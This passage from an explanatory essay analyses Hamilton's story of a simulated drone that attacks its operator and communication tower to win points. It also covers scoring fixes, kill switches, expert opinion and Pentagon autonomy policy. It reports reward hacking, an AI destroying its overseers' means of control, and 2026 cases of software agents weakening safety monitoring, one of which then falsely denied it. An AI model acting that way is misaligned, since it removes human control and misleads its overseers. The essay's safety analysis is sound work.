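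The last column shows a better repair, which is to award points only for authorised strikes. This removes the incentive in Hamilton's story, because the drone can't earn more than 70 points by attacking the operator or the tower. If it attacks either one before getting any approvals, it earns nothing. If it waits until it has made all seven authorised strikes, it keeps those 70 points but gains nothing from the other three sites.

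This rule could create a different problem. The drone still misses out on 30 points because of the three refusals, and it could win them by getting the operator to say yes. If it also wrote the reports that the operator relied on, training might favour reports that left out a civilian lorry parked beside the launcher. Still, the fix is simple, and the trainers in the story have to miss it twice, first when they choose the scoring and again after the operator's death.

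### What the story takes for granted

Even with the bad scoring rule, a drone would not necessarily learn to attack its operator. The scenario also needs these assumptions:

- The drone can fire without a yes.
- Losing contact with the operator does not stop it.
- The operator and the tower exist in the simulation as things it can attack.
- During training it happens to try attacking them, often enough for the extra points to affect what it learns.

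The drone in the story can evidently fire without approval, since it attacks its operator, yet it doesn't ignore the operator's refusal and hit the missile site. This is consistent only if a "no" blocks a strike on a site, silence lets the strike go ahead, and nothing blocks shots at anything else. The operator would then have a veto, but the write-up describes a human giving the final "go/no go", which sounds more like permission. If the weapon stayed locked until someone said yes, a drone that killed its operator would never fire again.

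On 1 June, The War Zone asked whether the designers had allowed the software to rewrite its own parameters, if it was supposed to need human input before a lethal strike. The software could have bypassed the operator without this ability, because the designers might have treated the operator's answer as just another input and not connected it to any lock on the weapon.

The War Zone also asked why the trainers deducted points for attacking friendly forces instead of "blocking off this possibility entirely", for example by geofencing, which sets boundaries in software that the drone can't cross. This seems the best of its questions, because training can still favour an action that loses points if it leads to a larger gain, whereas a hard limit prevents the action.

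It also suggested a shut-off, which could be a separate remote kill switch, a self-destruct device, or a way to disable the weapons, engines or sensors. A switch that worked through the same communication tower would be useless once the drone had destroyed the tower. Steve Wright, an aerospace engineer at the University of the West of England, told the BBC that designers address this sort of problem by adding a second computer, programmed by "old-style techniques", which can "pull the plug" when the first does something strange. The second computer doesn't learn from points, so the drone's scoring can't corrupt it. But somebody has to define "strange" beforehand, and a missile launched at a friendly tower may look much like one launched at a SAM site unless the computer knows where the tower is.

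In at least two real projects, engineers gave the trained software far less to control than the drone had in Hamilton's scenario. Fortune (2020) described ARTUMu, an Air Force program for the U-2 spy plane, built on a game-playing algorithm from the AI company DeepMind. In simulation, it gained points for finding enemy targets and lost them if the U-2 was shot down. The scoring was similar to that in Hamilton's scenario, but ARTUMu was learning to work a radar. Bad scoring could have led it to search in the wrong places, but not to shoot anyone.

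Sandia Lab News (2026) describes drones trained by reinforcement learning to evade pursuers, again in simulation. The trained part only chooses a path, which a separate control module follows. A Sandia researcher said the team liked the method because such behaviour is very hard to program by hand. For the same reason, the results of training may be hard to predict.

The drone's first attack on the communication tower would have to be more or less an accident, because points can't reinforce something it has never done. The benefit would come only later, when the operator's refusal failed to arrive. The program would probably stumble on the attack in a crude simulation with a few things to shoot at and millions of runs, but it might never do so in a detailed one. Forever Wars noted that disrupting communications is a normal preliminary to bombing air defences, and thought good tactics would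 suggest attacking the tower. A drone that had practised on enemy towers would be more likely to try a friendly one.

Hamilton was therefore right that the incentive is clear without an experiment. His claim is less convincing if he also meant that we can tell without one whether a drone would learn to act on that incentive.

### What the experts thought

Shanahan, the retired general who had first taken the story for a war game, was the most dismissive. "It couldn't have happened," he told DefenseScoop, then softened this to say he didn't think it could have happened "the way it was described". He also called it a stretch to think that anything in the scenario was "other than fictional right now", which leaves open whether later technology could make it possible. He did not identify a technical step that would fail, and his confidence seems to have come mainly from the Pentagon's review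 process.

Peter Lee, a professor of applied ethics at the University of Portsmouth who studies military drones, came closer to Hamilton's view. Lowry's *US Air Force denies AI drone 'killed' operator in simulation* quotes him calling the scenario "absolutely credible". But Lee thought it very unlikely to happen with a real aircraft, because of all the checks before take-off and because testers would want predictable and reliable results at every stage. This is compatible with Hamilton's claim, since a drone could misbehave in an early simulation and never fly.

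Scharre agreed that programs trained by reinforcement learning often do surprising things. He gave the example of one that learned to play Tetris. It played badly at first, then learned to pause the game just before the last block fell, so that it never lost. But he told DefenseScoop that such surprises are rarely about a program "having some higher-level understanding and then turning on its controller". More often the program takes its directions literally or finds a loophole in the scoring.

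This is a fair objection to the language of the story, in which the system "started realizing" that the operator was in its way. It is a weaker objection to the scenario itself, because a drone could learn that shooting at a certain spot was followed by more points without understanding what an operator is. But the Tetris program only had to press one button, and it benefited immediately. The drone would have to destroy a tower and then benefit over several later strikes, which is much harder to discover by trial and error. Scharre still thought the scenario was "a good thought experiment", because he wanted people in the military to worry about what might go wrong.

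So did Probasco, the former Navy officer, who was "glad that people like Col. Hamilton are worried about this sort of scenario." She connected it to what AI researchers call the alignment problem, the difficulty of getting a system to do what people intend, and recommended careful design and safe testing. Horowitz, the Pentagon official, went further, saying the thought experiment "should increase confidence" in the department's ability to deploy AI safely. That seems too generous. Imagining a failure is useful, but it makes a weapon safer only if someone then changes the design or tests for the fault.

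### Would the review have caught it?

Shanahan trusted the review because of Directive 3000.09. The version then in force, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding.

Whether Hamilton's drone would have needed this review depends on the same ambiguity about permission. The directive calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, even if the operator can override it. A drone that attacked unless someone vetoed the strike would fit that definition. The directive exempts some defensive uses, but a drone sent to hunt SAM sites would probably not qualify.

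A drone that waits for a person to choose each target is "semi-autonomous", and the directive exempts it from senior review as long as it has no autonomous mode. The definition depends on what the weapon is "intended" to do. Suppose engineers intended their drone to wait for approval, but a software flaw let it fire when nobody answered. Officials could classify this drone, which is the one in Hamilton's story, as semi-autonomous and skip the senior review.

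It would still have to go through ordinary testing. The directive requires realistic tests of both kinds of weapon, "including analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior", and clear procedures for operators to switch functions off. If Shanahan meant the whole process, including these tests, his case was stronger. But testers find only the problems they think to look for, which is a good reason to tell stories like Hamilton's.

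The Department of Defense's 2012 directive had a rule that fitted the tower attack almost exactly. It required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to be designed so that they would not select and engage new targets by themselves if they lost communications. The 2023 version omits that sentence but keeps a more general requirement that a weapon unable to complete an attack as its operator intended must break off or ask for more input.

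Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original policy, reviewed the new text line by line in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*. He noted that testing once had to "ensure" that weapons worked as expected and now has to "provide sufficient confidence" that they do, which he called a softer requirement. He also called the waiver for urgent military need, which was already in the 2012 version, an "escape clause" from the approval process.

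The directive also does not guarantee that a person approves every strike. The War Zone had written that American policy keeps a human "in the loop" for lethal force, but Horowitz (2025), who helped revise the directive, wrote in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that no such requirement exists. The directive asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which can mean something looser than approval of each target.

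Outsiders have little evidence of how well the senior review works. Human Rights Watch (2023) cited a 2019 Congressional Research Service report that found no weapon known to have gone through the review. In January 2023 a defence official declined to tell campaigners whether any had gone through it since. DefenseScoop (2023) put similar questions to the Pentagon over several months and was still receiving little information in October. Shanahan may have known of reviews that were not public, but he gave no example of a fault being found in one.

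The rules he relied on may not last either. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum giving the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). A week later Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator and former Marine, wrote to the defence secretary about the danger to American troops if the new version cut testing short or weakened operators' control over the use of force. Gallego's main worries were friendly fire, harm to civilians and enemies manipulating hastily fielded weapons.

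### Software agents in 2026

More recent evidence comes from software agents, a different kind of AI. These programs, usually built on large language models, carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. In October 2026, ABC News reported, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI thought this might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

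These cases make Hamilton's general worry more credible, because real systems interfered with a check on their own behaviour without anyone asking them to. They are not evidence that anyone ran his simulation in 2023, and they differ from his scenario in important ways. The drone in the story learns from points and has to discover the attack by chance during training. A language model has already learned a lot about how computers and organisations work, so it may find a way round a safeguard it never encountered in training. The agents' job was to work on software, and the monitoring they could reach was also software, whereas the drone has to find and destroy a physical tower. OpenAI also did not establish that its agents were trying to get a higher score. A drone directed by a language model might need less trial and error than Hamilton's, but it would still need a weapon that could fire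 without human approval.
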